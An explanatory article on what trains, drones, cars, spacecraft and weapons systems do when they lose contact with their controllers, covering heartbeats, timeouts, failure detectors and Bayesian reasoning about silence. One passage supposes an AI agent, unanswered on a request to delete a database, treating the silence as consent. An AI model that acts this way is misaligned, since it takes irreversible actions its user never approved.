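# What autonomous systems are set to do when they lose contact with their controllers

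## What does it mean for a machine to act when its controller goes silent?

Many machines take commands from a driver holding a lever, a remote pilot or a program on a distant server. Each needs a loss-of-contact response, which is the action its designers or owners have set it in advance to take once it treats contact as lost. Most of these responses are protective, but a few use force or destroy data.

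The New York subway, which opened in October 1904, had one of the earliest dead man's handles. The driver had to keep a hand on the control handle while the train was moving; if the hand came off, the equipment cut the power and applied the brakes. *The New York Subway*, a 1904 account of the line, describes the device as a recent invention that first entered practical service there. *Some Subway Ifs and Don'ts* (1904), a question-and-answer column for new passengers in The New York Times, explained that the train "would stop automatically" if the driver died.

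Eighty years later, in November 1984, the Soviet Union exercised Perimeter, a system with a similar trigger that would instead produce a launch order. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, by the nuclear analyst Blair (1993), described a radio station that the general staff could switch on in a crisis with a "fail deadly" message. The station would then form the launch order if its instruments detected both a break in communications with the staff and nuclear explosions nearby. Blair thought the system was almost wholly automatic, but ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reported that it was not.

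Both machines are dead man's switches, mechanisms that act when an expected human signal stops. The Soviet one also required further evidence before it acted. Otherwise they differ only in the action someone chose for the switch to trigger, which was stopping a train in one case and launching nuclear weapons in the other.

### The parts of the mechanism

The controller is the person, team or system entitled to direct a machine and to stop it. The link is the channel they use to exchange messages. In a train cab the link is hardly more than a spring and a switch, but for a remotely flown aircraft it is a pair of radio channels. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator to its air traffic staff, separates the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status back. Failure of either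 one counts as a lost link, so a pilot whose commands still reach the aircraft but who no longer receives its status has lost contact.

A machine needs some way to tell whether its controller has nothing to send or contact has been lost. The usual method is a heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals to show that the sender and the link still work. The timeout is the length of silence after which the machine treats contact as lost.

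The original dead man's handle did not require a repeated heartbeat signal from the operator. It relied on steady pressure, which the weight of an unconscious person can also supply. In January 2003, near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a train driver had a heart attack at the controls. The driver's slumped body kept the pedal down, so the brakes never came on. The train derailed on a curve, and seven people died, including the driver. Users also defeat these devices on purpose. Some people in powerboats tie the kill cord, which should cut the engine if they fall overboard, to the boat instead of to themselves.

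Railways dealt with the problem by requiring periodic action from the driver instead of constant pressure. A common European design makes the driver hold down a pedal or button for 30 seconds and then briefly release it. American locomotives carry an alerter, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines as a device that monitors variation in the driver's use of the controls. If the alerter detects none within a set time, it starts a sequence of sounds and lights. If the driver still neither moves a control nor acknowledges the alarm, the brakes stop the train. The driver's ordinary use of the controls thus serves as a heartbeat signal, and the alarm gives a driver who is merely inattentive a chance to respond before the machine acts. The federal rule for passenger trains, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in February 2026, sets no single timeout. Each railroad must choose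 its own, taking account of maximum speed and the signal system, and record its reasons.

### Five families of response

After the timeout, nearly everything a machine might do falls into one of five categories. The table lists them in rough order of consequence.

| Response | What the machine does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends its activity | A lawn mower's blades stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle |
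| Hold | Stays where it is, ready to resume | A camera drone hovers when its remote control drops out |
| Return | Goes back to a known place | The same drone flies back to where it took off |
| Continue the task | Carries on with its last instructions | A mapping drone finishes its route because its owner has set it to ignore a lost link |
| Escalate | Uses more force, takes more authority or does more irreversible harm than in normal operation | A program deletes its owner's files after seven days without a login |

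The family a response belongs to depends on how far the machine departs from its normal work, not on how much harm follows or whether anyone would object. An armed drone that carries on with an attack it had already begun is continuing its task, although it may kill people. The program that wipes a disk is escalating, although the only loss may be some old documents that the owner wanted gone.

The order also depends on the machine. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for a widely used drone autopilot, lists the available responses by increasing severity: no action, a warning, hold, return, land, stop the motors at once, and flight termination, which switches off the flight controls and can release a parachute. Severity here means how drastically a response interferes with the flight, so carrying on is the mildest choice and stopping the motors is the second most severe.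 This is a sensible ranking for a machine in the air.

### Why stopping is not always safe

The same failure, a complete stop, can be harmless in one machine and catastrophic in another. HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014) gives the example of a train, which is usually only delayed if it stops, and an aircraft, which crashes if it stops flying. Puschner (2024), in lectures on real-time computing at TU Wien, attributes the difference to the system's surroundings. Train signalling has a safe state that it can reach when something breaks, but an aeroplane's flight control system has no such state during flight, so its computers must keep providing at least a minimum of service after a fault. Engineers call such a system fail-operational.

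A pilotless aircraft that loses contact with its controller has to keep flying until it can end the flight somewhere acceptable. Its options depend on which of its systems still work. If a drone on an automatic flight loses track of its position, the PX4 autopilot tries to return it to base. If it lacks the data for that, it tries to land the drone where it is, and if that fails, it simply descends.

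Cars can brake when they lose contact with a remote operator, but that does not make them an easier case. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cars driven remotely over a mobile network, draws on an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers. In the simulation, a car loses its link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line while another vehicle follows behind. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that straight-line braking could be unsafe. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions and gives no rate of real collisions, but it is enough to show that braking should not be treated as a harmless default.

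Brettin and colleagues also distinguish between a minimal risk condition and a safe state. A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle enters when it cannot continue its trip. A safe state is one that poses no unreasonable risk. A car stopped in a motorway lane may be in a minimal risk condition but not in a safe state.

In its most useful sense, "fail-safe" describes a design in which a failure leads to the least harmful state available, which may still be a bad one. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that leading car-safety standards left the term undefined and that writers in other fields contradicted one another. Some used it for a system designed not to fail at all, which is nearly the opposite meaning. The most careful usage in the survey comes from the International Atomic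 Energy Agency, which calls a component fail-safe only with respect to a stated kind of failure in a stated situation. By that standard, anyone who calls a car's emergency stop fail-safe must also specify the failure and the road.

Fail-deadly systems are instead designed to retaliate or destroy when command is lost. An enemy who kills the controller therefore triggers the act that the killing was meant to prevent.

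### Silence, refusal and malfunction

Three events can cause a controller to lose control of a machine's next move, or appear to outside observers to have lost it, and each calls for a different reaction.

Silence means that the machine receives no messages from its controller. The controller may be dead, asleep or busy, the radio may be out of range, an opponent may be jamming it, or the machine's own receiver may have broken. The machine may be unable to distinguish between these causes.

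Unlike silence, an explicit order to stop shows that the controller is present and has made a decision. Designers usually provide separate equipment for it. PX4, for instance, supports a kill switch on the remote control that stops the motors immediately and is separate from the settings for a lost link. Somebody has to press a kill switch, whereas a dead man's switch is triggered when somebody lets go. The two are easy to confuse because both make many machines stop, but their effects differ when the preset response to silence is to continue or escalate. The order to stop normally travels over the same link that has failed, so if a machine carries on in silence, nobody can call it back until the link returns. If a controller orders a halt and the link then fails, the halt should remain in force.

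A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what its designers set it to do, with or without a working link. Aviation rules clearly separate malfunction from a lost link, which is planned for. Under the FAA definition reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, an aircraft that loses its link should perform "a predictable or planned maneuver". Air traffic staff can look up the plan and clear the way for it. If the aircraft departs from the plan, the FAA notice requires them to handle it under a different rule. The worst case is commonly called a fly-away, which Law Insider's *Fly-away definition* describes as a lost link combined with an aircraft that no longer follows its programmed procedures.

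Engineers sometimes design a component to produce no output once it has failed, reasoning that no output is easier to handle than wrong output. Stolte and colleagues found wide agreement on the term fail-silent for such a component. But if the controller itself goes silent this way, every machine that relies on its heartbeat signal will start its own loss-of-contact response, even without an attack or a broken cable.

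### Who works out the response

All the responses described so far were written by people in advance. A drone owner picks one from a short list and can check for a poor choice before take-off by reading the setting and trying out combinations of failures in a simulator that PX4 provides.

An AI agent, meaning software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, may have no preset response to silence. Suppose an agent asks its user for permission to delete an old database and gets no answer. If its designers wrote a rule for this case, such as to wait, the agent is no different in principle from the train. If they did not, the model has to work out what to do from the task and whatever other information it has. It might wait, do only the harmless part of the job, or treat the lack of an objection as consent. People can test how the agent behaves in a sample of such situations,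 but they cannot look up its response in the settings, because the model does not produce one until the silence occurs.

A middle ground is for designers to set the goal and let the machine work out how to reach it. Brettin and colleagues argue that a car which brakes without regard to its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless. A better car would perceive the road and calculate the least risky path to a stop. An agent that has no rule for losing contact has not even been given a goal for that situation.

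### Why the choice has to come first

A machine that has lost contact with its controller cannot ask what to do. Brettin and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle. The car calls a remote operator, who starts guiding it between the barriers, but the connection degrades halfway through. The operator can no longer steer, and the automated system was not designed for these conditions. If no one has decided in advance what the car should do, it is in what the paper describes as an undefined state, and it might run into the workers or brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it.

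Since no one can guarantee a reliable enough mobile connection, they propose deciding before the trip whether a vehicle may be operated remotely. They would allow it only in places where a dedicated system can bring the vehicle to an adequate minimal risk condition if the connection fails.

Designers who don't specify what a machine does when it loses contact are still choosing a response, because a moving machine keeps moving. A drone under manual control keeps following the last position of the pilot's sticks until the timeout, which is why PX4's manual warns that the timeout must be short. Without a timeout, the drone's response would in effect be to keep flying that way.

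Precommitment means fixing a future action now so that it is hard to withdraw later. Its weakness is that the designer has to choose the action without knowing why contact will be lost or what the circumstances will be. Some designs leave room for correction. By default, most of PX4's failsafes hold the drone in place for a set number of seconds before the chosen action begins, so that a user who still has a working channel can step in. Other designs use a lease, which is authority that expires unless the controller renews it, or hysteresis, which requires stronger evidence to regain a permission than to lose it. The value of these safeguards depends on how much harm a false trigger would do, meaning a response set off by something other than the event it was meant for. A subway driver's hand slipping off the handle delays passengers by a few minutes, but a retaliation system that mistakes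 a broken cable and an earthquake for a nuclear attack could launch a nuclear strike.

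## How does a machine decide that contact is lost?

A machine can detect only that no message has arrived for some time, so its designers have to decide how long it should wait before treating contact as lost. It cannot observe the cause, such as a dead controller or a broken cable.

### Heartbeats and timers

MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, part of a messaging standard for drones and their ground stations, describes a typical arrangement. Every component regularly broadcasts heartbeat messages, even when it has no commands to send, and listens for heartbeats from the others. On radio links the usual rate is one per second, and a component usually treats another as disconnected after four or five missed messages. The standard doesn't fix either number because the right choice depends on the channel.

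Each heartbeat that arrives restarts a timer in the receiver. If the timer runs out before the next heartbeat, the receiver marks the sender as possibly failed. It removes the mark if a later heartbeat arrives.

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, pointed out two flaws in this method. The timer for each heartbeat starts when the previous one arrives, so an unusually fast heartbeat makes a false alarm on the next one more likely. And if the link badly delays the sender's last heartbeat before a crash, the receiver starts its last timer only when that heartbeat arrives. The worst-case detection time is therefore the timeout plus the longest delay the link can produce. In many systems, that delay is orders of magnitude longer than the average.

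A receiver can set its deadline for each heartbeat message based on when the sender is due to transmit it. If heartbeats are sent every η seconds and the receiver allows δ seconds for each to arrive, it will detect a sender crash within δ + η seconds, regardless of delays or losses on the link. The basic version of this method requires the sender and receiver to have synchronized clocks.

Heartbeats can also continue after the sender has stopped working properly. MAVLink's documentation warns against sending them from a separate part of the program that doesn't detect faults elsewhere, because that part could keep transmitting after the rest had failed. The pedal in the Waterfall train had a similar defect, since the weight of an incapacitated driver's legs could hold it down.

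Timeouts differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on failures inside data centres, describes a protocol that detects a broken network link in under 50 milliseconds. By default, a DeltaQuad drone turns for home after 60 seconds without contact, according to the company's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*.

### Dead or merely slow

Without a limit on message delay, no timeout is long enough to distinguish a failed controller from a slow message. Suppose the timeout is five seconds and a working controller's message takes six. When the timeout expires, the machine has exactly the information it would have if the controller had failed. Raising the timeout to a minute causes the same error when a message takes 61 seconds. If the link never loses a message and always delivers within a known time, a designer can set the timeout beyond that limit,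 and silence then proves that something has failed.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no protocol can guarantee that a group of computer processes will reach a decision if messages can take any length of time to arrive and even one process might stop without warning. The processes must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1, as when several databases must agree on whether to record a transaction. The result holds even if the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but it assumes that the processes have no synchronized clocks, which rules out timeouts.

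The proof first shows that any such protocol has a starting state from which both outcomes are still possible. It then shows that, from any such undecided state, some order of message deliveries leads to another undecided state. Repeating this step forever produces a run in which every message eventually arrives but the processes never reach a decision. No process in that run has crashed, but the protocol stalls because it has to allow for a crash that it cannot rule out.

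Fischer and colleagues assumed, rather than proved, that a dead process looks the same as a slow one. They proved that, under this assumption, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one process might fail. They said agreement was still possible in practice, but that engineers had to add realistic assumptions about timing. A timeout is one such assumption, and its reliability depends on how well it fits the actual link.

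### Completeness and accuracy

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, accepted that the assumption would sometimes be wrong and asked what could still be achieved. Their failure detector keeps a list of processes it suspects of having crashed, and can later remove processes from the list. They judged it by completeness, which requires it to eventually suspect every crashed process, and accuracy, which limits its mistakes about processes that are still running. A detector could easily be complete by always suspecting every process, or accurate by never suspecting any, but it would be useless either way.

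They also outlined a way to pursue both. Each process regularly sends a message to show that it is still running. If no message arrives from a process before its timeout expires, the others mark it as possibly failed. If a message then arrives, they remove the mark and lengthen their timeout for that process. If message delays have no limit, these false alarms may never end. In many practical systems, the timeout eventually grows long enough to prevent them, at least for as long as the task requires.

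How long a machine should wait before deciding that contact is lost depends largely on the consequences of being wrong. Chandra and Toueg designed their algorithms to treat suspicion as an imperfect "hint". A false suspicion could delay a decision but not make it wrong, so the algorithms could use timeouts close to the average delay. They contrasted this with Isis, a toolkit for building distributed systems, which forced any suspected process out of the group. Each mistake removed a healthy process, and enough mistakes could shut the system down. Isis therefore needed timeouts closer to the worst-case delay, and its version at the time waited more than ten seconds.

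A machine can use a shorter timeout when its response to lost contact is reversible. A drone that pauses when it suspects a lost link can resume if the suspicion is wrong. A program that deletes files should wait longer, because the deletion may be permanent. By default, the drone autopilot PX4 holds the drone in place, which is reversible, before it takes any further action.

Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy for 13 failure detectors on a real network, using computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. They tested most of the detectors by replaying 24-hour recordings of heartbeat traffic. With heartbeats every 10 milliseconds and no crashes, the lowest rate of false suspicions among the replayed detectors fell about 350-fold when the researchers allowed two seconds for detection instead of 50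 milliseconds. When they allowed more than half a second, a design that combines a short and a long record of recent arrivals was most often the most accurate. Under tighter limits, the best detector depended on the conditions and the measure of accuracy.

Even correctly suspecting that contact is lost has no effect on the machine at the other end of the link. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives the example of Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many computers. By default, it waits 40 seconds before declaring a computer unreachable, and another 300 seconds before removing the programs assigned to it. If the computer is only cut off, it keeps running those programs while the controlling software lists them as dead, so for several minutes the two sides act on conflicting information.

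### Counting false alarms

In a simple case the price of a short timeout is easy to calculate. Suppose a controller sends one heartbeat a second, the link loses 1% of them, and each loss is independent of the rest. The machine treats contact as lost after three misses in a row. A false alarm then begins whenever three misses follow a heartbeat that got through, and the probability of that is 0.99 × 0.01³, or just under one in a million. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the expected number of false alarms per machine per day is:

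86,400 × 0.99 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.086

That is about one every 12 days, which the owner of a single drone might tolerate. A fleet of 10,000 would have about 855 a day.

If the machine waits for five misses, the probability of a false alarm falls by a factor of 10,000, and the whole fleet has about 0.09 false alarms a day. The machine takes two seconds longer to notice a real loss, which seems a small delay for such a large reduction in false alarms.

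Chen and colleagues worked a similar example in reverse, starting from the performance they wanted. They wanted a crash detected within 30 seconds, with at most one mistake a month on average, corrected within a minute on average. With 1% of heartbeats lost and an average delay of 0.02 seconds, their method gave one heartbeat every 9.97 seconds, with 20.03 seconds allowed for each to arrive. With these settings, a mistake happens only if three heartbeats in a row are lost or late.

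### Losses come in bursts

Both examples assume that losing one heartbeat doesn't make losing the next more likely. Chen and colleagues noted that in practice this holds only if the heartbeats are far enough apart, and that the necessary gap depends on the system. Whatever blocks one heartbeat will probably block the ones around it, so sending ten a second instead of one may add much less evidence than the arithmetic suggests.

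The same fleet could also have the same 1% loss because its vehicles drive through tunnels. One per cent of a day is 864 seconds, so if each tunnel takes 30 seconds to drive through, a vehicle loses contact about 29 times a day. Every outage is long enough to trigger both the three-miss rule and the five-miss rule, so the fleet has about 288,000 alarms a day under either. Waiting the two extra seconds doesn't prevent any of these alarms, because the timeout would have to be longer than the 30 seconds spent in the tunnel.

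Jamming and power cuts can also cut off contact with many machines at once. An average of 0.09 false alarms a day can't be used to predict when all 10,000 machines will lose contact within the same few seconds.

Measurements of real links show this kind of clustering. In Wang and colleagues' quietest recording, half the gaps between heartbeats were no longer than about 10 milliseconds and 99.9% were under 68 milliseconds, but one lasted 219.7 seconds. A gap that long requires roughly 22,000 consecutive losses, which would practically never happen if losses were independent, even on a link that dropped half its messages. The gap counted as only one false suspicion, but it made up most of the time that the detectors were wrong.

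Messages may also be delayed rather than lost. *AQUILA* (2025), a paper on long-range drone communication, describes flights over city and suburban areas in which a drone on a cellular link spiralled up to 500 metres. The researchers recorded no lost packets at any height, but large spikes in delay. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) reports on a flight that combined cellular, satellite and drone-to-drone links. Delivery dropped to almost nothing for periods and then surged, because the software held later packets until delayed ones arrived, so that it could release them in order. A receiver's timer may expire while an intact heartbeat is still waiting in such a queue.

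A machine in a tunnel can correctly conclude that it has lost contact, but not that something has happened to its controller. This distinction matters a great deal for a system that treats silence as a sign of attack. It hardly matters for a drone that flies home, since the drone can't receive commands in either case.

### From silence to attack

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause once some evidence of it has appeared:

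P(attack | silence) = P(silence | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(silence)

The first term on the right is the chance that an attack would cause silence. The last term is the chance of silence from any cause, including ordinary faults.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being attacked on any given day. An attack cuts the link 90% of the time, and ordinary faults cut it on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100 million days, there would be 1,000 attacks, 900 of which cut the link, and about 100,000 days when the link went silent without an attack. When the link goes silent, the chance that an attack caused it is therefore 900 in 100,900, or about 0.9%. That is roughly 900 times higher than the chance of an attack before the link went silent, but the cause is still almost certainly a fault.

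A second source of evidence can change this greatly. Suppose a sensor detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of other days, whether or not the link is working. It would give an alarm in 855 of the 900 real cases and 100 of the 100,000 ordinary ones, so when silence coincides with an alarm, the probability of an attack is about 90%.

But the same power cut, storm or damaged cable might affect both the sensor and the link. If the sensor gives a false alarm on 10% of the days when the link has failed for ordinary reasons, the system gets 10,000 false confirmations instead of 100.

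| Evidence | Days with an attack | Days without | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence alone | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Silence and an independent sensor | 855 | 100 | 90% |
| Silence and a sensor that shares a cause with the link | 855 | 10,000 | 8% |

Testing the sensor on its own might not reveal the problem. Link failures are rare, so the sensor's overall false-alarm rate would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.11%, even though the extra errors all fall on the days when the system relies on it.

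Adding more sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three sensors each give a false alarm on 10% of silent days, independently of one another, alarms from all three would raise the estimated chance of an attack to about 89%. If the three always agree, their alarms would leave the estimate at 8%, the same as an alarm from one sensor.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed daily chance of attack, which nobody can measure. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, as someone might believe in a severe crisis, the probability of an attack given silence alone is about 47%. This problem of inference arose with real weapons in the Soviet Perimeter system.

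### When separate warnings have one cause

In 1961, US bomber headquarters suddenly lost contact with NORAD, the air defence command, and with three early-warning radar sites, all on lines that were supposed to be independent. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* dates the failure to 24 November. As Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* recounts, staff had to assume a Soviet first strike. All the lines turned out to depend on one telephone switch in Colorado, which had failed. A bomber crew averted a response by contacting one of the radar sites directly, over a channel that didn't depend on the switch.

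A single event can disrupt sensors that are far apart. On 23 May 1967, early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom, thousands of kilometres apart, all appeared to be jammed at once. Air Force officials first blamed the Soviet Union, and commanders began preparing aircraft for a nuclear war. According to the Space.com article *How a 1967 Solar Storm Nearly Led to Nuclear War*, the cause was an exceptionally strong solar flare.

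Sensors also fail independently. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, an incident the National Security Archive includes among early false warnings. Unrelated errors can coincide. The Canadian Pugwash Group describes a night during the Suez crisis of 1956 when American air defence staff received four alarming reports, including one of unidentified aircraft over Turkey. The aircraft were a flight of swans, and the other three reports had separate innocent explanations. Such a coincidence is less likely when errors are independent, but a command that receives reports from all over the world will occasionally encounter one.

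People often rely on working communications to discover that an alarm is false. During a false missile warning in 1979, the warning centre asked the radar sites, which saw no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, judged that the situation would have been much more serious if communications had been down. When a system treats silence as an alarm, the failure that triggers it may also prevent people from checking it.

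Waiting would give the link time to recover or other evidence time to arrive, but some systems allow little time to wait. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* warns that, with American missiles on high alert, leaders have only a few minutes to identify an error. A timeout long enough to outlast most faults may be too long for the response the designers intended.

### An adversary who chooses the moment

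The discussion so far has treated lost contact as an accident with some natural frequency, but an adversary who can cut the link can choose when to do so, perhaps during a storm that has already disabled the second sensor, or when the machine's response would do the most damage. Past records of link failures are then little help in predicting the next one.

Even a brief or partial interruption can disturb control. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately caused brief congestion on 5G networks carrying commands to drones. Commands arrived too late or not at all, and in one set of measurements 12 out of 210 went missing. Delays were low again once the interference stopped. Interruptions like these could make a machine hard to control without lasting long enough to trigger its timeout. A machine that lengthens its timeout after every false alarm might be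 especially vulnerable, because an adversary could use repeated short interruptions to make it wait longer.

If someone deliberately cuts the link on one ordinary day in a hundred, the Bayesian probability that silence alone means an attack falls from the 0.9% calculated earlier to less than 0.1%. An attacker might also leave the link working during a real attack, so that a system waiting for silence never reacts. Both possibilities make silence weaker evidence of an attack than it would be if links failed only by accident.

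Cryptography offers only partial protection. A controller can sign its heartbeats so that nobody else can forge them, but signatures can't show whether missing heartbeats were blocked or never sent. Anyone who can block the link for longer than the timeout can therefore trigger a response that depends on silence alone, without breaking into the machine or sending it a command.

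## What do aircraft, trains and spacecraft do after losing contact?

When the timeout runs out, a drone, a train or a space probe starts a sequence that engineers wrote long before. A state machine is a convenient way to describe it: a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For a loss-of-contact response, the list has to give the states, what triggers each one, how long each may last, what the machine does in it, and what has to happen before normal operation resumes. A simple drone might have these:

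| State | What the drone does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Follows the pilot's commands | The timeout runs out |
| Hold | Hovers or circles | The link returns, or a hold timer runs out |
| Return | Climbs to a set height and flies to base | The pilot regains control, the drone reaches base, or a fault makes the trip impossible |
| Land | Descends | The drone touches down |
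| Flight termination | Stops flying, perhaps under a parachute | Nothing, since the drone cannot undo it |

### Uncrewed aircraft

Holding gives the link time to recover. A drone with rotors can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so it circles, which pilots call loitering. Both use battery or fuel, and both keep the aircraft where the link failed, which is unlikely to restore the link if a hill is blocking the radio signal.

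Returning brings the aircraft closer to the transmitter, so the link may recover on the way. But the aircraft needs to know its position and have enough energy for the trip. It also has to clear any obstacles on the way, so a return often starts with a climb. Landing on the spot takes less energy and doesn't require a route, but the aircraft may come down in a lake or on a motorway. Flight termination usually damages or destroys the aircraft, so it makes sense only when letting it fly on would be worse, for instance because it is heading for a town.

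Each temporary state needs a way to end even if the link never returns. Otherwise, an aircraft ordered to loiter until the link returns will keep circling until it runs out of fuel. If the aircraft hands back control at the first heartbeat it receives, a weak link can make it switch back and forth between flying home and obeying the pilot. Hysteresis prevents this, for example by requiring ten seconds of steady heartbeats before the pilot regains control.

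Air traffic controllers have to keep other traffic away from an aircraft that can't take instructions, so they mainly need to know where it will go. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), a graduate project for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, found that manufacturers and operators were using different procedures, which made the flights harder to predict. MITRE wanted a quick way to compare how proposed procedures would work for air traffic control, partly because a standard procedure could help more uncrewed aircraft fly in shared airspace. A related project report, *UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization*, noted that these aircraft could not see and avoid other traffic. The same manoeuvre can therefore be riskier for them than for an airliner with a dead radio, whose pilot can still watch for other aircraft.

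NASA researchers have also simulated lost-link procedures for large uncrewed aircraft in representative airspace, using real airspace procedures (Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*).

One reason to prefer a simple plan is that other people can predict it. An aircraft that works out the best route after losing contact might get home sooner but cause more trouble for everyone else.

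### Computing a lost-link plan

The best response to a lost link may change during a flight. *Optimal Lost-Link Policies for Unmanned Aircraft* (Kim, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) considers an uncrewed aircraft that watches a wildfire while crewed aircraft work nearby. If it loses its link, it can keep collecting useful information, but doing so risks a malfunction or a collision. The researchers' method computes a policy, a rule that gives the best action for every situation the model allows. They also extended the model to include the chance that the link comes back.

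This is a sequential decision problem, because each choice affects which choices remain later. The standard way to write one is as a Markov decision process, in which the value of being in situation s is:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

R is the immediate reward for the action, minus any expected losses. P is the probability that the action leads to a new situation s′, and the sum is over all the situations that could follow. A computer can start at the end of the flight, where the values are known, and work backwards.

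Suppose a drone earns one point for each minute of filming. While the link is down, each minute of filming also carries a 0.5% chance of a collision that loses 300 points, an expected loss of 1.5 points. Flying home earns nothing and carries no risk. If the link can't come back, the drone should fly home at once, because each extra minute of filming loses more points on average than it earns.

Now suppose the link has a 10% chance of returning each minute, and that filming carries no collision risk once the pilot is back in control. Staying then preserves a chance of finishing the job safely. With seven minutes of filming left, staying one more minute loses half a point on balance, but it also gives the drone about a 10% chance of six safe minutes afterwards, worth about 0.6 points, so staying is just worthwhile. With six minutes left, staying is slightly worse than going home, so the best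 policy is to keep filming until six minutes remain and then go home.

The answer depends heavily on the 300-point penalty for a collision. If the penalty were 150 points, the expected loss would fall to 0.75 points per minute, and the drone should keep filming even if the link will never return. A person has to set the penalty, because no calculation can determine how many minutes of fire footage are worth a given risk to a crewed aircraft.

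A computed policy can still be predictable if the operator works it out before take-off and shares it. But a policy with hundreds of branches would be hard for air traffic staff to use in a hurry. A planner could restrict the computer to a few simple routes. The plan would be slightly worse for the aircraft, but other people could follow it.

### The Fire Scout that flew the wrong way

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, near its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. Operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off, FlightGlobal reported. The helicopter was supposed to return to base, but it veered northwest. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) quoted a Navy captain as saying that it flew 23 miles (37 km) and entered restricted airspace. It was then about 40 miles from Washington, according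 to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, and The Register also mentioned an unfortunate action by a user. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quoted a Navy spokesman as saying that the program meant to bring the aircraft straight back had not worked "as planned". The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts and moved the resumed flights to Yuma, Arizona. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) gave 20 September as the date for resuming them.

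The incident became serious because both the link and the planned response failed. Lost-link software runs far less often than the software for normal flight, so its faults can stay hidden for longer, and they appear when the pilot can't correct them. The operators had a second way to reach the aircraft, which helped more than the preset plan. Another ground station might not have helped if a jammer or a broken onboard receiver had caused the loss of contact.

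### How long a train may run in silence

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a signalling standard that lets trains cross borders without changing equipment. In ETCS Level 2, a computer called a Radio Block Centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. Onboard equipment monitors the train's speed and brakes if necessary to stop the train from passing that point, whether or not the radio is working.

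A train that stops receiving messages can't just carry on, because the Radio Block Centre can no longer tell it if conditions ahead change. ETCS limits this danger with two settings. T_NVCONTACT is the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the Radio Block Centre before it reacts, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *T_NVCONTACT*. M_NVCONTACT sets what that reaction is.

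The NV in M_NVCONTACT stands for "national value". RSSB's *National Values Standard*, from Britain's rail safety and standards body, describes national values as settings that an infrastructure manager uses to fit the behaviour of trains to the needs of an area. M_NVCONTACT has three options: a train trip, which applies the emergency brake; the gentler service brake; or no reaction. Even with no reaction, the train still has to stop at the end of its movement authority. A railway might reasonably choose this option where braking on a false alarm would leave trains standing in awkward places.

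In Germany, a train applies its service brake after 40 seconds without contact, according to *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS auf den Strecken der DB Netz* (2022), an overview from DB Netz AG, the company that then ran most of the country's tracks. Sweden's national values allowed 100 seconds before the service brake, according to Wåhlander (2015) in *Signal*. A later consultation draft from Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration, cut the limit to 60 seconds and kept the service brake. A train at 160 km/h covers about 1.8 km in 40 seconds, 2.7 km in 60 and 4.4 km in 100.

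The timer starts when the Radio Block Centre creates a message, not when the message reaches the train. A badly delayed message therefore can't allow the train another full period without contact, which avoids one of the flaws Chen and colleagues found in ordinary timeouts.

Trains that lose contact face stricter rules for resuming than for stopping. The European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of its handbook for drivers, explains what happens after lost contact triggers the service brake. The driver sees the words "Communication error". If a new, consistent message arrives while the train is still moving, the brake command ends. If the train stops before receiving a new movement authority, the system shortens the old one to end at the train's current position. The driver then needs the signaller's permission to go further, even if the old authority covered several more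 kilometres of clear track.

The handbook exempts places that the railway has identified as radio holes, where it expects no signal. Losing contact there is not evidence of a fault, so the countdown would stop trains unnecessarily.

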